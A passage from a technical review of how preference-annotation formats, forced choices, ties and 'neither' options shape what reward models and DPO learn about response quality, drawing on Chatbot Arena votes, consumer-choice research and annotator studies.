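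Chen and colleagues did not have the text of the prompts, only labels such as "complexity" and "creativity" that a language model had assigned. A request for a poem in 2023 and a request for a sonnet with a hidden message in 2024 may have received the same labels. They calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the rise. That figure depends on an assumption about how much of the variation in votes any set of features could explain, and the recorded ones explain only 2%. Under a more generous assumption, unrecorded features would only have to matter as much as the recorded ones. Harder prompts probably account for a small part of the rise, though they could account for more than the figure of 36 suggests.

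If the rise does come from the visitors, better models have made both-bad pairs much rarer by any fixed standard. By August 2024, the share for an unchanged pair of models was 17.8 points above its May 2023 level. Subtracting this from the actual August 2024 share of 20.6% leaves about 3%, which is roughly how often a visitor with May 2023 standards would have rejected both responses. The subtraction is crude, and the margin of error extends to about 8%, but even that is less than half the original rate. The votes end in August 2024, so it is unknown whether people's standards have kept up with the much stronger models released since.

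Votes can become stricter because visitors expect more of a response or because they check it more closely, and the researchers could not tell which had happened. If visitors had learned to notice more errors, the earlier votes missed some pairs in which both responses were bad.

Either way, a both-bad share is hard to interpret without knowing when the pairs were judged. Chen and colleagues suggest including some unchanged models in every round of comparisons to measure the shift. When they estimated the shift from other models' contests and subtracted it, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Nobody made this adjustment for Anthropic-HH. Its responses date from 2022 or earlier, and the three annotators who rejected a quarter of their sample judged it about two years later, when they had far better assistants for comparison. Some of the pairs they called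 bad may have seemed acceptable to the people who first labelled them.

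## What annotators decide on when neither response is acceptable

The annotator who labelled the joke pair had to choose between a story about the Eight Immortals and a pointless question about homophones. The dataset records that the story won, but not why. A short argument suggests that the reason had little to do with helpfulness:

1. On the main criterion, neither response gives the annotator a reason to prefer it.
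2. The annotator has to name a winner anyway.
3. So something else settles the choice, either a lesser feature of the responses or chance.

Annotators for Anthropic-HH had to choose one of the two responses, although the researchers later discarded the weakest preferences. It is less clear how often annotators had no reason for their choice.

The argument also applies to two good responses when an annotator has no reason to prefer either one, as with two sensible lists of side dishes. Experiments on choices between two good things are therefore relevant, but they can't show whether people choose differently once they have decided that both options are useless. Annotators in that position might read less carefully or care less about getting the answer right.

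### When one bad response is less bad

One objection is that bad responses often differ in how bad they are. For example, an annotator has good reason to prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer. In such cases, the argument fails at its first step, and developers interpret the label correctly.

A simple model shows when this objection succeeds. Let *d* be how much better response A seems to the annotator than response B on the main criterion. Let *l* be how much more A has of some lesser feature, such as length, and let *w* be how much the annotator cares about that feature. Finally, let *e* stand for passing influences such as mood or a lapse of attention. The annotator picks A if

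*d* + *wl* + *e* > 0.

Suppose an annotator mentally scores responses on a five-point scale and gives the longer one an extra half point for its length. If we ignore momentary influences, the annotator will choose a response that is two points more helpful whatever its length, but will choose the longer response when the difference in helpfulness is only 0.2 points. So length may affect how annotators judge every pair, but it decides the label only when the responses otherwise seem about equally good or equally bad.

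The objection therefore succeeds when one response is clearly better on the main criterion *and* the annotator can see that it is. For example, an annotator given two wrong answers to a shortest-path problem can't tell which is closer without working through the network. Similarly, one of two false statements about an unfamiliar subject may be much nearer the truth, yet *d* is close to zero for an annotator who doesn't look the subject up.

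The annotator sees both flaws in the French letter. But without a settled view on which is worse, they may choose based on whichever flaw happens to stand out.

Yeh and colleagues' re-annotation doesn't show how often the objection holds, because their annotators could answer that both responses were bad but could not then say which was worse. In some of the 40 pairs they rejected, one response may have been clearly less bad than the other.

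### Chance or a consistent detail

When the main criterion doesn't settle the choice, consistently favoring some detail does more harm than choosing at random, because a reward model can learn that preference. Consistent and random choices can look alike in a finished dataset, but they lead to different results when people judge the same pair again.

| What settles the choice | Same annotator, asked again | Two different annotators |
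|---|---|---|
| Chance | Same answer half the time | Same answer half the time |
| A detail on which tastes are evenly split, such as a jokey tone | Nearly always the same answer | Same answer about half the time |
| A detail that most people like, such as confidence | Nearly always the same answer | Usually the same answer |
| Position on the screen, reshuffled each time | Same answer half the time | Same answer half the time |

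Annotators may disagree because each consistently applies a different preference, so low agreement doesn't prove that they chose at random. High agreement doesn't prove that one response was better either, because annotators who all like confident answers will agree on the more confident of two wrong ones.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge picked at random or consistently followed some detail. Yao and colleagues' language models barely beat chance when they judged pairs of wrong answers, but they may not have been guessing. A model that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, but it would still be right only about half the time if length had nothing to do with correctness. To find out what the models did, one would have to check whether their picks followed length, tone or order, and whether they made the same picks again.

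### What shoppers do

Consumer researchers have studied choices of this kind for decades. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, asked 190 students to imagine buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. Some saw one attractive product in each category, and others saw two. All could decline to choose, to collect more information or to look for other products.

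When the second product was about as attractive as the first, the share of students who put off choosing rose by 12 percent. This is odd on the usual economic view, because a shopper who was willing to buy the first product still could. Whether the products differed on two features or four made no significant difference. Dhar concluded that people hesitate because the options are close in overall attractiveness, not because there are many features to weigh. In a later experiment, the effect shrank when students had first practised trading features off against money, which suggests that some of the hesitant students had not yet worked out what they wanted.

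Dhar remarks that an undecided shopper may defer or may pick at random. An annotator under forced choice can't defer, so some undecided annotators would be expected to pick at random. That is an inference, since Dhar's students always had the option to defer. He also distinguishes indifference, in which a person doesn't care which option he gets, from indecision, in which he isn't ready to commit. Most annotators would probably be indifferent between the two replies to the joke, but undecided between the French letter and the English summary.

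The students Dhar studied hesitated between good products. Under the economic theory of search, as Dhar describes it, people should also decline to choose when no option is attractive. An annotator with two equally bad responses therefore has two reasons to decline, because it is hard to choose between them and neither is attractive.

Other consumer research suggests that people in this position look for a reason rather than choose at random. Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option supported by the best reasons. *Why Is the Trivial Important?* (Brown and Carpenter, 2000) applied this idea to product features that make no real difference. It argued that shoppers treat such a feature as valuable when doing so helps them make a choice, and reported two experiments that support this account.

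*The Effects of Trivial Attributes on Choice of Food Products* (Miljkovic, Gong and Lehrke, 2009) explains the standard example, silk in shampoo. Silk does nothing for a shampoo's color, texture or cleaning power. A shopper will first compare price and evidence that the product works, and if one brand is clearly better on these, the silk hardly matters. But if the brands look the same, she may buy the one with silk because silk suggests luxury, even if she knows it does nothing. The process is the same in the argument about annotators, with length or tone in place of silk.

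Brown and Carpenter add that the same trivial feature can count for a product in one set of options and against it in another, depending on which gives the clearer justification for a single winner. An annotator could likewise prefer the story about the Eight Immortals because it is longer and shows some effort, then reject a long answer in the next pair because it rambles. Length would count in favor of the first response and against the second. If annotators often reason this way, trivial details will do less damage than a consistent preference for length would, because their effects will partly cancel out.

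This possibility is more serious with only two options, as in preference pairs. From earlier work, Miljkovic and colleagues expected a reason in favor to work best with three or more brands, and reasons for and against to work equally well with two. They tested this by having 60 students choose among brands of green beans, orange juice, canola oil and toaster pastries. Each brand was slightly better than the others on one important attribute, so that none was the obvious choice. In half of the conditions, one brand also had a trivial attribute. The beans, for example, were "French-cut", a term that only five of the students claimed to know and all of them said did not matter. The researchers concluded that the number of brands was critical to whether a trivial attribute had an effect and in which direction. It also mattered whether the attribute belonged to the product or to a promotion,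 such as a free cookbook with the oil.

Forcing a choice can change survey results even when the options stay equally complex. Penn, Hu and Cox (2019) found in *The Effect of Forced Choice with Constant Choice Experiment Complexity* that people's willingness to pay differed between forced and unforced choices. The researchers favor unforced choices.

These experiments make the argument about annotators plausible, but they don't match annotation exactly. Shoppers choose things for themselves, while annotators judge on behalf of a stranger or according to a set of guidelines. More importantly, Dhar's equally attractive products and the food brands were all things a person might reasonably buy, so nobody had to choose between two unacceptable options.

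### Answers from people with no opinion

Political scientists use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives to satisfy a question without holding an opinion on it. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that the answers were so weakly related on several issues that many people seemed to have had no stable opinion to report. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

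A paid annotator has at least as much reason to answer as a survey respondent, because the job is to give answers. Non-attitudes differ slightly from tie-breaking, because a person with a non-attitude may have no reason for their answer, while the shopper with the silk shampoo has made up a reason and could state it.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language model responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or about 20%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

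The researchers sorted these 44 cases by their likely cause. They called 25 of them (57%) non-attitudes, including the greeting. Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have seen it differently the second time. The same thing probably happens with the French letter.

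The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most feedback consists of non-attitudes. The researchers also assigned the causes largely by subject matter. When a person's score for a greeting changed, they counted it as a non-attitude because there isn't much in a greeting to have an opinion about. That seems sensible, but they were making a judgment about greetings and didn't observe what the person was thinking. The score could also have changed because of what the person had read just before.

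In one of the cases, a model had repeated the user's prompt word for word, which is plainly a bad response, and the same annotator scored it once at 47 and once at 1. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the 47 to careless reading. If they are right, people can be erratic even about an obviously useless response. But this was only one annotator, who was scoring a single response rather than choosing between two.

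In a second dataset, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that unstable answers didn't scatter evenly in both directions. Even scatter would have been fairly harmless. In this dataset, 100 annotators scored how harmful *prompts* were, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each person's scores for prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of these scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

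The less consistent half of the annotators also scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. So a developer who treats unstable answers in this dataset as random noise would get a systematically more lenient picture of what people find harmful.

The inconsistent annotators may still have had real opinions. Someone who thinks nearly every prompt in the set is extremely harmful will score them all close to 100, which leaves little room for inconsistency. Someone with moderate views has more room to vary. This could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would partly mean removing moderate ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

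Annotators in PluriHarms judged what users asked for, not pairs of responses, so the 18.6% does not estimate how many preference labels are wrong and does not directly concern bad responses. The finding that answers from people with unstable views can lean in one direction still applies to preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues also grant that comparing two actual responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about values, and that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

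### Confident wrong answers

When both responses are false, the most worrying detail that might settle the choice is how confident each one sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confidence affects people's judgments in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. The models they used are now old, but their findings are about readers, who have presumably changed less than models have.

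One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses for overall quality from 1 to 5, and a different group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. False statements and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed less about false statements than about refusals, which is unsurprising because false statements take more work to check.

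In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many false statements, especially in confident responses. They also thought the cautious responses contained more false statements than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers admit they were not unbiased judges, but the gap fits the worry that annotators mistake confidence for accuracy. More confident responses also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good responses strike people as more confident.

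This is probably the best evidence that a particular detail, in this case tone, sways judgments of flawed responses, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Many of the responses contained errors, so the experiment is closer to a choice between two bad responses than anything in the research on shoppers. But the crowdworkers rated each response separately and never had to pick the better of two false ones.

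It also points to a flaw in the original argument. Suppose two responses are both false, and one is more confident. If the annotator believes the confident one, she picks it because she thinks it is a good, true response. She would give the same label if the form let her reject both, so the forced choice has done no harm here.

Irrelevance is much easier to notice. To check attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response to the prompt with one that a model had written for a completely different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. An annotator who saw two misplaced responses would presumably notice that both had failed. So the argument from forced choice applies best to pairs that are off topic or ignore the instruction, such as the joke pair, and less well to pairs of plausible falsehoods.

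In the same check, annotators also more often marked the misplaced responses as false and as self-contradictory, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response either. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of a response and then find faults to match. If so, an annotator's stated reason for a choice isn't reliable evidence of the actual reason. Someone who picked the story about the Eight Immortals for its length might sincerely say that it was more helpful.

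### Watching annotators read

One way around this problem is to watch what annotators do. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text in 1,000 pairs from the helpful split of Anthropic-HH. Annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them, which let the researchers record what each person read and for how long. Three of the 300 annotators judged each pair, and each had to pick a winner.

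The annotators often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly towards the end. In 54% of trials they reread a section, most often in the response they went on to choose. de Langis and colleagues suggest that people like to confirm that their choice is good rather than check that the other response is bad.

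Stopping early works well enough if one response is good. If both are bad, an annotator who stops early may compare only the openings and miss a false or irrelevant passage near the end. However, annotators who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed, so skipping text didn't noticeably make the labels less reliable.

In the records, annotators showed no tendency to pick the first or the second response, so position is unlikely to explain these labels. The chosen responses in the 1,000 pairs averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, which could mean either that annotators like length for its own sake or that the longer responses contained more help.

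About 18% of annotators went back and forth between the two responses, and these annotators were more likely to disagree with others. de Langis and colleagues interpret this as indecision. Annotators may go back and forth when the main criterion doesn't settle the choice, but this behavior doesn't indicate whether both responses were good or both were bad.

One example shows how hard it is to infer an annotator's reason from reading times. A user asks for interesting flavorings to mix with beef patties. One response mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then adds that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The other asks whether the user would like something such as a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator picked the response about mayonnaise and lingered on the remark about weapons. The annotator may have found the remark funny enough to choose that response, or may have been baffled by it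 and chosen the response for naming more ingredients. This probably isn't a case of two bad responses, since the other response suggests two flavorings.

### Asking the same people again

Repeated judgments test more directly whether chance plays a part. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one of the responses drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier judgments.

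| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Nearly a third of these participants' preferences changed within three days, even though the participants had several advantages over most annotators. They had asked the questions themselves, the responses came from recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

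Fewer than 64% of the preferences were coin flips. A repeat rate of 68% would imply that figure if every preference were either completely fixed or a coin flip, and the form had only two answers. But the form also offered "about the same", and a participant who moved to that answer no longer preferred the same response. Many preferences are also leanings that are neither fixed nor random. The difference between "slightly" and "much" would make sense if chance matters more when two responses are close, but with so few judgments from ten people, it could also be luck.

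The researchers did not look for bad responses, and the study may not include any. It still suggests that if people keep fewer than three in five of their slight preferences between two answers to their own questions, they will probably be no more consistent when choosing between two equally bad answers to a stranger's question, unless a detail such as length or confidence consistently sways them toward the same one.

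To see which of these happens, researchers would need to take pairs that independent judges call both-bad and that have no obvious lesser evil, rewrite one response to be more confident or longer without changing its content, and ask the same people to choose on two separate days. Doing the same with pairs of good responses would show whether badness itself makes a difference. None of the experiments described above does this. The reading records from Anthropic-HH would be an easy place to start, because they are public and probably include a fair number of both-bad pairs, judging by Yeh and colleagues' sample. Someone would only have to mark which pairs those are.

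Yeh and colleagues' work can't settle the question, because their annotators wrote down reasons only for the new labels, and the dataset contains no reasons from the people who made the first choice. It is reasonable to infer from the two responses that the story about the Eight Immortals won on some trivial detail, but nobody observed this.

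## What a comparison can and cannot record about quality

A reward model can't learn from the label on the joke pair that both replies were bad, because the formula linking its scores to people's choices uses only the difference between the two scores.

### Scores without a fixed zero

Let *a* and *b* be a reward model's scores for responses A and B to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator picks A is

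P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. This is the logistic function of the reward gap, *a* − *b*. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible.

Now add any amount *c* to both scores:

(*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*

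The scores enter the formula only through this difference, so the probability is the same for every *c*.

A reward model that scores two responses 3.0 and 2.8 predicts that 55% of annotators will pick the first, and so does one that scores them −3.0 and −3.2. The responses could be two sensible lists of side dishes or two useless replies to a joke, and no number of labels on the pair would show which. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that, for models of this type, two sets of scores predict the same choices only if they differ by a constant. Enough comparisons can therefore determine the difference in score between any two responses to a prompt, but not how high or low the scores should be overall.

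The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores −3 on another. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure.

A reward model does pick up some indirect information about absolute quality, because the same network scores responses to thousands of prompts. If replies that dodge the question lose to real answers in many pairs, the network will probably give dodges low scores everywhere, even when both responses in a pair are dodges. But those low scores only place dodges below the better replies in other pairs, and training doesn't set a score at which a response becomes good enough.

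Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that using a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses always produces a winner, even if all of them are unacceptable and the winner is only the least bad.

### The same property in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it uses an implied score for each response. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write this score as

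β ln(*p* / *p*₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here *p* is the likelihood that the model being trained writes the response, *p*₀ is the likelihood that its frozen copy does, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. DPO puts the difference between two such scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

The DPO loss, which training tries to minimize, also stays the same if both likelihoods are multiplied by the same factor, because this adds the same amount to both scores. For example, the loss is the same whether training doubles the likelihood of the chosen response and leaves the rejected one alone, or halves the likelihood of the chosen response and quarters that of the rejected one. In the second case, the model becomes less likely to write either response, and the loss doesn't determine what it will write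 instead.

### What equally bad pairs teach

Suppose many annotators judge the same pair and a share *p* of them pick response A. A reward model fits these labels best when it predicts exactly that share, which means a reward gap of

*a* − *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If the annotators choose at random, *p* is 0.5 and the best gap is ln 1, or zero, which is correct for an equally bad pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that the ideal DPO model keeps the relative likelihood of two such responses the same as in the frozen copy.

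Real datasets usually have one label per pair, and training on a single label always widens the score gap in favor of the winner. The effects of opposing labels cancel only across many similar pairs. A large network can memorize individual labels, and then the effects don't cancel at all.

Random choices can also shrink reward gaps that should be large. If annotators who check the facts pick the more accurate of two responses 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2. If annotators can't check the facts in a quarter of such pairs and choose at random, they pick the more accurate response only 80% of the time overall, and the gap falls to 1.4. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but with less confidence than it should.

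If annotators share a preference for length and pick the longer of two wrong answers 70% of the time, the reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of the longer answer. The reward model may also add this bonus for length when it scores good responses. Suppose 62% of annotators would prefer a short list of side dishes to a long one, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.5 in favor of the short list. With 0.85 added for length, the long list scores 0.35 higher, so the reward model ranks the two lists in the wrong order.

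How much of this preference for length carries over depends on the rest of the data. Suppose both responses are bad in a quarter of the pairs, where the longer one wins 70% of the time, and length makes no difference in the other pairs. The longer response then wins 55% of the time overall. A reward model that applies one rule about length to every pair would learn a reward gap of only 0.2 between the longer and shorter response. A more flexible model might learn that length matters only when both responses are bad, if it can recognize such pairs.

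*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a more general version of the problem, in which choices partly reflect a "default", a habit that doesn't depend on careful judgment, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. The Bradley-Terry model can represent such a default, so a good fit to the labels doesn't show that the default is absent. The default reverses the order of a pair whenever it outweighs the difference in quality that annotators noticed. A better reward model design can't separate quality from the default without further assumptions, because different mixtures of the two produce the same choices.

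### A large gap need not mean a large difference

The reward gap between two responses measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If two wrong answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the other, so the gap would be large even though both answers are equally useless.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether one score per language model can predict how often any model beats any other. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that named a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across 1.8 million votes, contests between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so a version predicted to win 70% of the time would win 76%. The researchers attribute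 this to people comparing near-copies on the few details in which they differ.

Preference pairs with two responses from one model may show the same effect. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because they scored whole models across many prompts rather than single responses. If the hypothesis is right, a reward model could learn to give two similar bad responses very different scores because of trivial differences between them.

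### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the response that an annotator chose, using pairs that it didn't see in training. Coin-flip labels limit the result. If a share *q* of the test labels are coin flips, even a perfect reward model will match only half of those, so its expected accuracy is at most

(1 − *q*) + *q*/2 = 1 − *q*/2

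In Yeh and colleagues' sample, both responses were false or irrelevant in 9% of pairs, and both were unacceptable for some reason in 25%. If every label on such pairs were a coin flip, the ceiling on accuracy would be 95.5% with 9% of such pairs and 87.5% with 25%. These ceilings are illustrations, not estimates for Anthropic-HH. On a small test, a result can slightly exceed the ceiling by chance.

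Ordinary disagreement among annotators further limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators for the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", instructing it to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. The reward model learned the majority preference and scored the informative answers higher almost every time. It still matched only about 70% of the test labels, and could hardly have done better with the labels split this way.

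The ceiling of 1 − *q*/2 applies only if the labels are random. Suppose annotators pick the longer response in 70% of the both-bad pairs, and these pairs make up a quarter of the test set. A reward model that has learned this preference can reach 92.5% accuracy, while one that scores only quality stays at 87.5%. A developer who compares the two by accuracy would choose the biased model.

A test can avoid part of this problem by using the share of people who prefer each response instead of one person's choice. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for each of 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and the predictions of a reward model trained on ordinary labels was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer, but only 0.57 for prompts with several. The subsets are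 small, but a lower correlation is what one would expect if single labels are a poor guide to what people prefer when several answers would do.

Training a reward model to leave a wider gap where simulated annotators were closer to unanimous improved the second figure to 0.63. This gives the reward model better information about the difference between two responses, but still none about how good either one is, since annotators would split five to five over two excellent recipes and also over two useless ones.

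### Why agreement is not enough

Annotators can agree almost perfectly because they share a preference that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose neither response in any pair is better, and two annotators independently pick the longer one 95% of the time. They will agree on about 90% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.81. This is excellent agreement by the usual standards, but their labels contain no information about quality. If each picks the longer response only 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.16.

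Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would have picked the better response about three quarters of the time. But if they shared a preference for longer or more confident responses, they could have agreed just as often while picking the better response no more than half the time.

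To find out what annotators are agreeing on, researchers need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as an answer key or a careful fact-check.

### What a tie adds

One remedy is to let annotators call a tie, which statisticians have known how to model for decades. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Glenn and David added ties to a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model in 1960, Rao and Kupper added them to the Bradley-Terry model itself in 1967, and Davidson proposed another version in 1970.

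Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't perceive very small differences. In their model, response A wins with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* − *α*)))

where *α* is the smallest difference that a judge can reliably notice. B's probability has the same form with the scores swapped, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie.

Davidson gave a win for A the weight exp(*a*), a win for B the weight exp(*b*), and a tie the weight 2*ν*√(exp(*a*) exp(*b*)), where *ν* sets how common ties are. The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the total. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's keeps the ratio of A's win probability to B's the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

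A tie is more informative than a coin flip because it records that the annotator saw little difference. But neither Rao and Kupper's model nor Davidson's uses the absolute level of the scores. Rao and Kupper's depends only on the difference *a* − *b*. In Davidson's, adding *c* to both scores multiplies all three weights by exp(*c*), so the probabilities don't change. A tie is therefore recorded the same way whether both responses are excellent or both are useless.

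### "Neither" as a third alternative

An answer such as "neither" is different because it compares both responses with something else. The simplest way to model it is to treat "neither" as a third alternative with a score *t* of its own:

P(neither) = exp(*t*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*) + exp(*t*))

The probabilities of choosing the two responses have exp(*a*) and exp(*b*) as their numerators instead. When *t* is 0, the probability of "neither" is 79% if both responses score −2 and 6% if both score 2.

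The table shows what annotators would do under each format, given the two pairs of scores from the first example. It uses Rao and Kupper's model for ties and follows Chen, Yang and colleagues in setting *α* so that responses with equal scores tie half the time. Percentages are rounded.

| Scores of A and B | Forced choice: A / B | With a tie: A / tie / B | With "neither": A / neither / B |
|---|---|---|---|
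| 3.0 and 2.8 | 55 / 45 | 29 / 50 / 21 | 54 / 3 / 44 |
| −3.0 and −3.2 | 55 / 45 | 29 / 50 / 21 | 5 / 92 / 4 |

Only the last column distinguishes the two pairs. It also preserves the ranking, because annotators who name a winner still pick A 55% of the time.

The new model has a similar limitation, because adding the same amount to *a*, *b* and *t* doesn't change the probabilities it predicts. The labels can therefore show how far each response is above or below *t*, but not where *t* is. Developers can set *t* to 0, but this only makes the annotator's acceptance threshold the zero point of the scale. Suppose two responses each score 0.5. A lenient annotator with a threshold of −1 would reject both 10% of the time, and a strict one with a threshold of 1 would do so 45% of the time. With *t* set to 0, a reward model trained on the strict annotator's answers would score the same responses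 two points lower than one trained on the lenient annotator's.

Rho and Lee argue that the threshold also depends on the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a creative piece that they would not accept in a factual answer. This seems right, so a score of 1 for a poem and a score of 1 for an answer that gives a date reflect different standards.

The growing share of "both are bad" votes for unchanged pairs of models in Chatbot Arena suggests that the threshold can also change over time. But Chen and colleagues found that, among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at around 66.5% in 2024. The third-alternative model predicts this pattern if *t* rises while the other scores stay the same, because the ratio of exp(*a*) to exp(*b*) doesn't depend on *t*.

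*DPO Unchained* (2025) distinguishes rejecting both options from being unable to compare them. An annotator who can't decide between two good poems might press "neither" if the form has no more suitable option. A model that treats every "neither" as a rejection would then score good responses too low.

### The objection from irrelevant alternatives

The third-alternative model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so the ratio between the probabilities of any two options doesn't depend on the other options available. Xu and colleagues explain why this is implausible for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. They split evenly between the answers "dog" and "cat". If the answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline", a model with IIA gives each a third, so adding a synonym for "cat" reduces the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third.

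This can make a reward model favor the type of answer that annotators choose less often. In one experiment, a model trained on sets of four responses to the Oppenheimer question, with three informative answers and one concise answer in each set, learned to score the concise answers higher. The simulated annotators still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, but the three informative answers split those votes, so each got about 23%, compared with 30% for the concise one. The experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, but the explanation doesn't depend on either.

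For reward models and DPO, this failure requires at least three options, so it doesn't affect ordinary preference pairs. Adding "neither" to a pair creates a third option. Xu and colleagues don't discuss that case, but the same reasoning applies. With *t* at 0, the third-alternative model predicts that annotators will reject a single response scored −2 in 88% of cases. If they see ten copies of it, the predicted rejection rate falls to 42%, although nobody would find a useless answer more acceptable after reading it ten times.

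The distortion is smaller with two responses, but it can still put a response on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose 60% of annotators find a response acceptable. If they judge it alone, its score is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.4, which counts as acceptable. If they see two nearly identical copies of it, each copy gets 30% of the choices and "neither" gets 40%. Each copy's score is now ln(0.3 / 0.4), or −0.3, which counts as unacceptable.

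It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Bakshi and colleagues had language models judge sets of three answers. When they pooled the results across prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the odds shifted by only about 10%, and by less within a single prompt. Their test didn't include human judges.

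A standard repair is the nested logit, which groups the two responses together and leaves "neither" outside the group. With *t* at 0, it gives

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + (exp(*a*/*λ*) + exp(*b*/*λ*))^*λ*)

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. When *λ* is 1, this is the third-alternative model. As *λ* approaches 0, the better response alone determines the probability of "neither", so a second copy makes no difference. This matches the definition of a both-bad pair, in which only the better response has to fall below the threshold. The cost is that developers have to estimate *λ* too, and it probably differs between pairs of near-copies and pairs of very different responses.

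### Recent models that use ties or rejections

Several reward models from 2025 and 2026 use ties, mostly outside language. *SoliReward* (2025), which scores generated videos, includes ties in training because discarding them wastes data and because training only on wins can leave isolated high scores for a video generator to exploit. It starts from labels that record whether a single video is good or bad, so its data includes information about absolute quality that an ordinary tie lacks. It contrasts its method with VideoAlign's, which uses both ties between two winning videos and ties between two losing ones.

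*EditReward* (2025) scores edited images. When two images tie but each is better in a different respect, such as one following the instruction more closely and the other looking better, it turns the tie into two opposite labels. If both labels train a single overall score, they pull the gap between the images' scores towards zero, just as two opposite labels chosen at random would.

Including ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026) trained world models, which predict how an environment will change, on comparisons between predicted sequences. In three test environments, keeping ties as even splits instead of leaving them out made a small and inconsistent difference. A program labeled the comparisons without error, so the result may not apply to ties that people declare.

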